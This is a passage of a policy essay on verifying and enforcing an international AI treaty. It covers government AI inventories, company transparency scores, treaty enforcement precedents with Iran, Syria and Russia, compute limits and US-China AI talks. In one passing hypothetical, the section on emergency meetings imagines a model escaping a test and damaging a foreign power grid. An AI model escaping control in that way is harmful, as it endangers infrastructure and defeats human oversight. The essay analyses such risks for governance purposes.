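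The same minister said that nobody keeps a central count of the AI tools in use. So the target shows that departments published what they had identified, but not how many tools they missed. The rules also let a department publish nothing about a tool if it cannot safely confirm that the tool exists.

The Netherlands has come closest to measuring how much government AI use is missing from public records. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies to list their AI systems and compared the lists with the country's public algorithm register. The bodies reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the register. Of the 433, 167 were still experiments, which a body might reasonably not register. But even if all the registered systems were among the other 266, only about 8% of those 266 would be registered.

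This audit could not detect a system that a body had left off its own list. According to a presentation by the court (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), the findings rest on what the bodies reported, with in-depth interviews at 11 of them, and exclude military and national security systems. The bodies rated 30 systems as high risk, but the court warned that they had a reason to avoid that rating, because it brings strict duties under the EU's AI Act.

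The register had grown to 1,000 algorithms by July 2025, but more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered none. The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, therefore called for a legal duty to register algorithms (*Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, 2025). But a legal or policy duty may not be enough. Australia required its agencies to publish statements on their use of AI from February 2025, and a year later researchers reported that many were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

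### What the companies disclose

A government's AI supplier might be able to confirm or contradict what the government declares. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the leading AI developers on openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no points. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each point independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

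Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave AI companies an average transparency score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26. The average was 17 points lower than the year before, but the researchers had replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, so the fall does not show that companies became that much more secretive. Companies did become less cooperative, as the share of those approached that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

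Companies scored especially low on how people use their models, averaging 25% on usage data and 29% on impact. The impact questions include one about each company's five largest government contracts. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero on impact, so none of them got the point for that question.

Even a company willing to disclose what a government uses its models for may not know. IBM and Writer, which mainly sell to businesses, scored highly on usage data, yet both disclosed that they lack information on how much their customers use the models and what for. The index gives credit for admitting such a gap and naming who has the information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that a company can track how and why people use a service it hosts. It cannot track the use of weights that a customer has downloaded.

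### Rivals have more to hide

American, British and Dutch officials mostly disclose civilian uses of AI, and they do so in countries with free newspapers and independent auditors. If they still leave out a good deal, rival states would probably leave out more under a treaty, because they would be describing the work of their armies and intelligence services to the governments they most want to hide it from.

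Honest mistakes would also make cheating harder to prove. Suppose a government has 400 uses of AI and accidentally leaves each one off its declaration with a probability of one in ten. It would omit about 40, and usually between 28 and 52. An equally careless government that also hides five targeting systems would omit about 45. Inspectors couldn't tell the two apart by counting omissions. They would have to look at which uses were missing, and a government caught with an undeclared targeting system could still claim it was left out by mistake.

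The treaty could push careless governments to report better, but it would do little about one that is deliberately hiding something. These registers are young, and officials respond to pressure. Britain went from seven records to 125 in about two years, once publication was compulsory. An inspectorate with permanent staff could also review the quality of each entry, as the IRS did until staff cuts led it to suspend its reviews in early 2025.

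GAO suggested that the IRS's tax investigators put a brief, general entry for sensitive AI uses in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate, restricted one. The same approach would help under a treaty. A state could admit that its intelligence service uses AI to translate intercepted messages without naming the targets. Other states could then check that specific claim against whatever else they learned.

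### Contracts, interviews and leaks

Contracts are a good place to look for undeclared uses, because buying software usually leaves a paper trail. IRS procurement staff warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI, but an official who tried keyword searches thought the searches were feasible. When a government buys software abroad, the seller's country may have its own copy of the records, so the government would need the seller's help to hide a false declaration.

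But published weights cost nothing, and many armed forces keep their contracts secret. A government may also get a model through another company. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Someone searching the department's purchases for Anthropic's name might have missed it.

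Interviews can fill some of these gaps. They helped GAO's auditors identify the missing tools at the IRS, whose staff had little to fear from answering. But an official in a police state would answer foreign inspectors after rehearsing or with a minder in the room. Officials can also answer honestly and still be wrong, as happened with those who did not know about ID.me's AI.

Leaks can reveal uses of AI that a government has not disclosed. American immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces, in May 2025. 404 Media reported on it the next month from leaked emails. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and other organisations cited that report in a letter of protest. Senators who wrote to the immigration agency in November still relied on press reports (Senator Markey's office, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security published details such as the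 app's supplier only in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*. That inventory appeared in January 2026, about seven months after the leak.

A treaty could require members to let staff report violations directly to the inspectorate, and to protect those who do. But if a report concerns secret military work, the government it would embarrass also decides whether to prosecute the person who made it. Other members could offer asylum, but that would help only those who managed to leave the country. Inspectors would also have to check what they are told, since a disgruntled employee may exaggerate and a rival's spy agency may plant a false report.

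An accident or a wrongful decision gives investigators a date, a place and someone who was harmed, so they can ask for a few specific records instead of searching a whole ministry. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, for example, came under scrutiny after it sent people demands for money they did not owe. But investigating incidents finds only systems that fail visibly, so it would miss a surveillance system that quietly works as planned.

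National intelligence agencies can detect military uses that the other methods mostly miss, because they can intercept messages, recruit insiders and take apart crashed drones. But an agency often can't publish good evidence without exposing its source, so countries with small intelligence services would have to trust its claims without seeing the evidence. They have reason to hesitate, since American agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

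### Which claims are easiest to check?

The table ranks claims about AI use from the easiest to check to the hardest, for a country with independent courts and newspapers.

| Rank | Claims about | Best evidence | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial services | Buying and testing the service; complaints | What business customers do with the output |
| 2 | Public bodies' decisions about individuals | Decision letters, appeals, audits, contracts | Uses that affect nobody visibly |
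| 3 | Policing and border control | Court files, wrongful arrests, suppliers' records | Covert surveillance |
| 4 | AI companies' internal use | Chip and workload checks, staff interviews, leaks | The aim of the research; small experiments |
| 5 | Military and intelligence systems | Captured equipment, spies, export records | Most analysis and planning |
| 6 | Human involvement in military decisions | Records released after the event | Whether the person exercised any judgement |

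The ranking depends mainly on whether outsiders experience the effects. If a tax office wrongly accuses someone of fraud, that person can appeal, and the appeal may reveal that the office used a model. Nobody outside an AI company notices when it uses a model to help develop the next one, although large projects are harder to hide than police software because they need so many chips. In a country without independent courts, the use of AI in policing and in decisions about individuals would be almost as hard to check as its use in military systems.

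### Promises that a human will decide

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but that neither government has explained how this will work. Unless the governments define "major" and "involved", even complete records could not show whether either side had kept the agreement.

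A more precise promise, such as "an officer approves every target", would still be very hard to check. Whether a drone waits for approval before attacking may depend on a software setting that its crew can change in seconds. Inspectors visiting in peacetime could confirm that an approval button existed, but not that officers would use it in a war or consider each target before pressing it.

Civilian agencies already have a milder form of this problem. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, because people and software usually work together. She thought it much easier to tell whether AI was involved at all. A treaty could therefore require states to keep records on any military system that involves AI in a decision, and leave investigators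 to assess the quality of human judgement.

After an attack, several records together could support a claim that a human decided:

- the software version and settings at the time, including whether the weapon could fire without approval
- what the officer saw on the screen, and for how long before approving
- how often officers on that unit rejected the system's suggestions
- the orders in force, the duty roster and any advice from a military lawyer
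- messages between the officer and the weapon, with times

The rejection rate may be the most revealing. Suppose officers approved 1,199 of 1,200 suggested targets, usually after ten seconds each, and the army's own tests had found that one suggestion in ten was wrong. Reviewers who caught only half of the errors would have rejected about 60. Although a human pressed the button every time, a single rejection suggests that the officers were approving whatever the system proposed.

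A government could invent such records after the attack. To make this harder, it could send a neutral body a daily hash of its logs, a digital fingerprint like those the proposed network taps would produce, and reveal the logs themselves only if there were an investigation. The hashes would show whether anyone had changed the logs since, but not whether the logs were true to begin with, because a program could have entered an officer's approval.

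The other side may have evidence of its own. If it jammed a drone's radio link at 14:02 and the drone struck at 14:10, nobody can have approved the strike in the eight minutes before it. The operator may still have chosen the target earlier, so whether the strike broke the promise depends on the promise's wording.

States would be reluctant to hand over these records during a war, because the records reveal how the army finds its targets and how quickly it reacts. An agreement could let them wait a year or two, or limit requests to strikes that killed many civilians. No investigation could repair the harm from a nuclear strike, so each government would have to judge beforehand whether a person really controls the other's launches, using the other's published policy and exercises and its own intelligence.

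## What would happen if a state cheated or withdrew?

If investigators find that a state has broken its commitments, somebody must rule that this counts as a breach, and somebody must respond. Most arms treaties give these jobs to different bodies. Inspectors report facts, a council of member states judges them, and the UN Security Council or individual governments impose any serious penalty. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that neither the IAEA nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can enforce its treaty alone. The two agencies' hardest cases show how the response to a breach can fail even after the breach has been detected.

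### Iran

Inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect that Iran ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 2003, while Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. That same day, Iran announced that it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025).

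Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

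The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be running, but inspectors also lost track of Iran's roughly 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains some 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities", and nobody outside Iran can say where it is.

Further pressure did not restore access. When the board passed another resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. On 9 September, 454 days after its finding, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador replied that American and Israeli attacks made safe access "materially impossible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026).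 The four Western powers behind the resolution say the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

The board had reported Iran once before, in 2006. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Wasil credits the sanctions with bringing about the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018. The IAEA followed much the same procedure in 2026, but Russia and China, which had voted for sanctions in 2006, this time joined Iran in condemning the referral, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

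### Syria and Russia

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the site and put up something else, but inspectors who visited the following year still found uranium particles. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Its board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

The OPCW went further with Syria, partly because its members found a way around a veto. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The OPCW's members responded by voting to let the organisation identify culprits itself. A new OPCW team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, the organisation's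 first such penalty.

The suspension did President Assad very little harm. Syria had also hidden part of its stockpile when it joined the convention in 2013, and this became known only after rebels overthrew him in 2024. The new government cooperated, and in July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's rights, according to Newsday. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs. The inspectors' earlier work gave the new government a record to correct and a way to regain its standing, but it had not made Assad's government declare its full stockpile.

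The OPCW has done much less against Russia. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies. Laboratories working for the OPCW have found a riot-control agent, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the front, but they did not determine who had used it. Wasil noted in November 2024 that the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the alleged violations. Russia has failed to win election to the organisation's executive council, most recently in November 2026, but that is a very small penalty for using chemical weapons. Russia's envoy complained that a politically aligned bloc now holds over a third of the seats, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.

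### What the veto protects

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can defeat a resolution by voting against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore block a penalty against itself.

The Security Council veto is a serious problem for an AI treaty because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members. The Council could punish India or Germany for hiding a data centre if no permanent member objected, but it could never punish the United States or China, whose compliance matters most. It also couldn't easily punish their close allies. Russia and China, for example, are now shielding Iran, which has no veto.

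Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every Security Council veto within ten working days. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the debate makes the vetoing country explain its vote in public, but the Assembly cannot override the veto.

The 2015 Iran deal included a procedure, called snapback, for restoring UN sanctions without letting Iran's supporters veto them. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025.

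Even so, someone has to apply the sanctions. Russia and China say the resolution behind the Iran sanctions has expired. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported renewal. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that the United States will now concentrate on updating the list of sanctioned people and companies. An AI treaty could copy snapback, but it would also need to fund its investigators in a way that no single member could block.

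### Do treaties change what states do?

These cases are a poor sample because agreements that states keep seldom make news. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a broader test. They combined 224 quantitative studies of treaties and based their main statistical comparison on the 82 of higher quality. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the researchers converted the results to a common scale.

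Two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only the trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In the other five fields, they compared treaties with and without four features: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines or expulsion, was associated with better results. They conclude that, outside trade, new treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

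This is bad news for a treaty that relies on transparency alone, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to join and which penalties to put in them. They may accept strong penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves few outsiders for comparison, and nobody can observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without it. Failing to measure an effect also does not show that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman call for better studies of when particular features work.

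Two of their other findings are relevant to the membership of an AI body. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because the negotiators weakened the text to reach consensus. Effects were larger when measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. The researchers think negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments, though a government may also sign because it has already decided to change.

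### Penalties for an AI treaty

The most obvious penalty is to stop selling chips to the offender. This would hurt a country that imports chips, but slowly, since the chips it already has would keep working. Suppose a country owns a million chips and normally buys another 500,000 a year. After one year of a complete embargo, it would have a third fewer chips than it would have had otherwise, and after two years, half as many. An embargo would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, unless Taiwan was willing to withhold manufacturing and the Netherlands chipmaking machines from their main protector. China already faces American chip restrictions, so it has less to lose.

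A supplier that runs a model on its own servers could cut off an offending state's access within minutes and restore it just as fast once the state complied. This speed makes a cutoff a better emergency measure than a chip embargo. It would be useless against a country with its own models or a copy of published weights. If suppliers used cutoffs often, customers would also learn not to depend on them, and after a few years the threat might no longer deter anyone.

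Trade measures have the best record in Hoffman's data, and the World Trade Organization shows one reason why. Under its rules, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it, including the country that won, so no single country can veto it. The injured country can then retaliate roughly in proportion to its losses. But the United States obstructed this system by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing country can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Proportionate retaliation would also be harder for AI, because the harm from a secret training run would be harder to measure in dollars than the harm from a tariff.

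An AI treaty would probably work best with graduated penalties, because many breaches would be clerical. If the only penalty were a full embargo, members would rarely use it. The table shows one way to arrange the penalties.

| Breach | First response | If it continues | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete declaration | A written query, with 30 days to correct it | No access to other members' confidential declarations | The inspectorate's staff |
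| Refusal to admit inspectors | Emergency meeting within 48 hours | Loss of votes and of access to shared models | A majority of the council, without the accused |
| Undeclared data centre | Inspection and constant monitoring of the site | No new chips; tariffs on AI services | A majority of the council, without the accused |
| Forbidden training run | Demand to stop; loss of access to shared models | Embargo; other members may drop the same limit | Automatic after an expert finding, unless the council votes to stop it |

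The last row works like snapback. The United States and China would resist it, since neither is likely to let foreign experts start an embargo against itself. If they insisted on a veto here too, the remaining deterrent would be each country's ability to drop its own limits when the other cheated. That threat might be enough between two powers that both feared a race, but smaller members could not make it credibly.

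A determined cheat could also exploit a graduated system, because each warning gives it more time. Emergency meetings can shorten the delay and let a government explain within hours that an incident was an accident, such as a model escaping from a test and damaging another country's power grid. But the Security Council can already meet at short notice, and it has met repeatedly on Iran without agreeing on what to do.

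### How fast would the response have to be?

Negotiators designed the 2015 Iran deal so that Iran would need about a year to produce the material for a bomb if it tried to break out, or build one before others could react. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an AI breakout might take hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important change. He adds that the most dangerous activities may take months, and that nobody yet knows.

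Computing speed can at least be compared with the pace of diplomacy. The declared site described in the section on inspecting chips has 100,000 chips and performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in training. The table shows how much computing it could do while others followed existing procedures.

| Procedure | Time | Training compute meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW short-notice inspection, from notice to entry | Up to 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
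| General Assembly debate on a veto | About 2 weeks | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Iran, from the board's finding to its referral | 454 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Syria, from the attacks on Latamenah to the loss of its vote | About 4 years | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is 10²⁴ FLOP, which this site would pass in about seven hours. The fastest procedure in the table, the OPCW's challenge inspection, is too slow to prevent that. It requires at least 12 hours' notice, and the host can take up to 108 more hours before letting inspectors inside. The power is unusually strong on paper, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, but no state asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

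The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. A developer needs weeks or months to prepare data, fix faults and test the result, and inspectors might notice. A higher limit would also help a great deal, because the same site would need 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Deployment, however, involves hardly any delay, since an army can reassign a model it already has the same day.

An AI treaty with a low limit therefore could not rely on a council to stop a breach after an inspector reported it. It would need physical restrictions already in place, such as the slow connections between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart favour. Another option is chips that stop working unless they receive a new licence every few weeks. Either would slow a violation, though a government could seize the building and rewire it, and no great power would want a foreigner to hold the licences. Brundage suggests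 that trusted AI auditors might eventually monitor quickly enough, but says nobody knows for which risks that is feasible.

Speed would not resolve disagreements about the facts, either. Brundage says few people doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He calls this the "last mile" problem. Inspectors might agree that a company had switched off a safety feature but not know whether it was preparing a dash or repairing a fault. A government that expected to have only hours to respond might attack first, and the Iranian case suggests that bombing can leave inspectors knowing less than before.

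### Leaving legally

A state can also leave a treaty without cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In November 2026 the head of an Iranian parliamentary committee said several bills to leave the treaty were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision, according to RIA Novosti.

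Three months' notice gives other countries time to persuade the state to stay or to prepare for its departure. This helps more with nuclear weapons than with AI, because a state that leaves a nuclear treaty still has to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. A state leaving an AI treaty could already have its chips, staff and data in place and start a training run the treaty forbids the day after it left.

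An AI treaty could require a year's notice of withdrawal, keep inspectors in the data centres during that year, and make a departing member return any chips or models it received as a benefit of membership. It could also state that withdrawal does not excuse earlier breaches. Each of these terms would discourage states from leaving but also from joining, especially if their governments expect AI to decide the next war. A state that plans to cheat would also have no reason to give notice.

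### Disclosure without limits

A state gives up much less by joining a treaty that requires only disclosure than by joining one that also restricts AI. Its army can keep all its systems, its companies can train whatever they like, and a new government can change policy without breaking the treaty. The state loses some secrecy, but the treaty will probably let it withhold the most sensitive information.

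Those same features make the treaty harder to enforce. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP clearly exceeds a limit of 10²⁴, whereas a declaration can be late, vague or incomplete to varying degrees. Few governments would give up valuable trade because another country gave too little detail about its use of AI in border surveillance.

Retaliation in kind works less well under a transparency treaty than under one that sets limits. If a state breaks a limit, others can drop the limit too and take away much of its advantage. If a state hides its uses of AI, others can stop declaring theirs, but that leaves everyone with less information, and the offender may not mind. Expelling the offender would free it from the duty it had neglected. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons avoided this with Syria by suspending the country's privileges "without prejudice to" its obligations, so Syria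 still had to declare and destroy its chemical weapons.

The numbers from the section on whether transparency makes states safer give a sense of the difference. Suppose the only penalty is expulsion, which puts a cheat back to the 2 that it would get from racing. With limits, a 50% chance of detection was then enough. With disclosure alone, complying paid 2.5 and undetected cheating 3, so expulsion would again work at 50%. But inspectors will find hidden uses much less often than large training runs. If they find only one in ten, the payoff for a cheat they catch, x, has to satisfy

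0.1x + 0.9 × 3 ≤ 2.5, which means x ≤ −2.

The other members would have to impose a penalty of 4 on top of expulsion. That is eight times the 0.5 that each gains from the treaty, so they probably would not impose it.

The treaty could instead reward members that filed complete declarations by letting them see the confidential parts of other members' declarations. Members that fell behind would lose access until they caught up. The staff could apply this rule at once, without a council vote or an embargo. It would encourage lazy governments to file, but a dishonest one could submit a plausible false declaration and keep reading everyone else's. A government could also join, learn what it wanted and withdraw, keeping the information.

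## What keeps the United States and China from agreeing?

These penalties and rewards would matter little unless the United States and China both joined the treaty, and neither is close to joining. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but they have not agreed to disclose any of their own uses of AI.

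### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the poor result to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. More than two years passed before officials talked about AI again.

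Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more definite "protocol" of best practices for keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, but the Chinese statement did not mention one.

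The two governments' announcements account for one meeting of their AI dialogue so far. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that officials had held it during the latest round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi was in Washington that week, and afterwards each government published a list of outcomes that included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. According to a comparison in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November 2026".

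The lists also differ on what to call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when one government describes what both have accepted.

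The same caution applies to Shenzhen, where the presidents met on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would satisfy the second version but not the first.

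China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, though Bessent's statement is the only public evidence that he did.

| Meeting | In a published text | Only in an official's description |
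|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue; a channel for AI incidents; a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communication | Exchanges on how to test models before release |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for coordination on safety and for human control | Human involvement in major military operations |

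The exchange due in November had still not happened by the 17th, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may be counting their conversations there as the exchange.

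The presidents' next chance to agree is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would come (Интерфакс's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026)). Trade will leave them less time for AI, because they have left tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each country, and the future of their tariff truce, for this meeting. A wider agreement among the G20 looks unlikely. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the group's agenda.

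### What Washington wants

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and promised that his government would encourage the technology rather than restrain it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He repeated his opposition to global regulation in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

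The administration is less hostile to international standards than this sounds, provided that it writes them. In May, Bessent said of the planned talks that the United States would put in its own best practices and values "and then roll those out to the world". He also said there would probably be no talks if China were ahead in AI (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). OpenAI's proposals for an American-led body fit this position much better than a UN agency does.

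The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements at home. A week after the UN speech, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could eventually produce much of the information about companies' internal AI use that a treaty would require, but nothing announced so far would let another government see it.

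The US government prefers voluntary measures, but it is willing to compel a company when it sees a threat to national security. On 12 June it used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5, which it had released to the public three days earlier. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. A president who wanted to make American developers report under a treaty would therefore have at least some legal tools.

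The technical lead matters more to the administration than any of this. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. His plans for the dialogue contain no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A lead gives the country that holds it time to respond if the other side cheats, but it also makes almost any limit hard to negotiate. For example, the United States might have 75 units of compute and China 15, in line with the UN panel's estimates. If both gave up half, the United States would still have five times as much, and China would have agreed to stay behind. If both accepted a ceiling of 15 units, the United States would give up four fifths of its compute and China none.

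Naval powers met the same difficulty in 1922, when Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers thought the ratio humiliating, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal twelve years later. A cap on the size of a single training run, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, avoids an explicit ratio because it would limit the best developers in both countries. But whichever country expected to win would still give up more by accepting the cap.

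American officials and experts also disagree among themselves. Bessent had to play down differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, and some members of Congress want tighter restrictions than either man does. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to place some constraints on Chinese AI in return for "modest constraints" on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think his approach would turn a useful exchange among technicians into an arms control negotiation, which they expect to fail.

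### What Beijing wants

Xi has sounded much more worried about AI than Trump. In a speech in Shanghai in July he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and in Washington and Shenzhen he repeated his call for human control of AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also called for respect for national sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, plainly a reference to American chip controls.

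China's conduct only partly fits this. It founded WAICO in Shanghai instead of waiting for the UN, and the organisation's announced functions do not include inspections. Like the United States, China stayed out of the 2026 declaration on military AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Beijing has asked for substantive technical talks without publicly stating an agenda or objectives for them, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics. Xiao makes this criticism from within China, as deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University.

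Since 2022 China has required many online services to file details of their algorithms with a regulator, and since 2023 it has regulated generative AI offered to the public. These rules require civilian services to disclose more to the government than any US federal law does. They do not cover the armed forces or models that companies use only internally. A treaty on civilian uses could draw on files that Chinese officials already hold, but they would object on sovereignty grounds to giving those files to foreigners.

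Chinese officials are also divided. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina's forum on the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a contest between security hawks, who distrust American technology, and officials who want faster development. She thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed some officials' minds. They first dismissed reports of its hacking ability as hype or as an excuse to deny China access. Later they worried that American companies could build such tools, keep China from using them and leave its telephone and transport networks exposed. Lee expects Beijing to pursue both rules and rapid deployment of AI agents.

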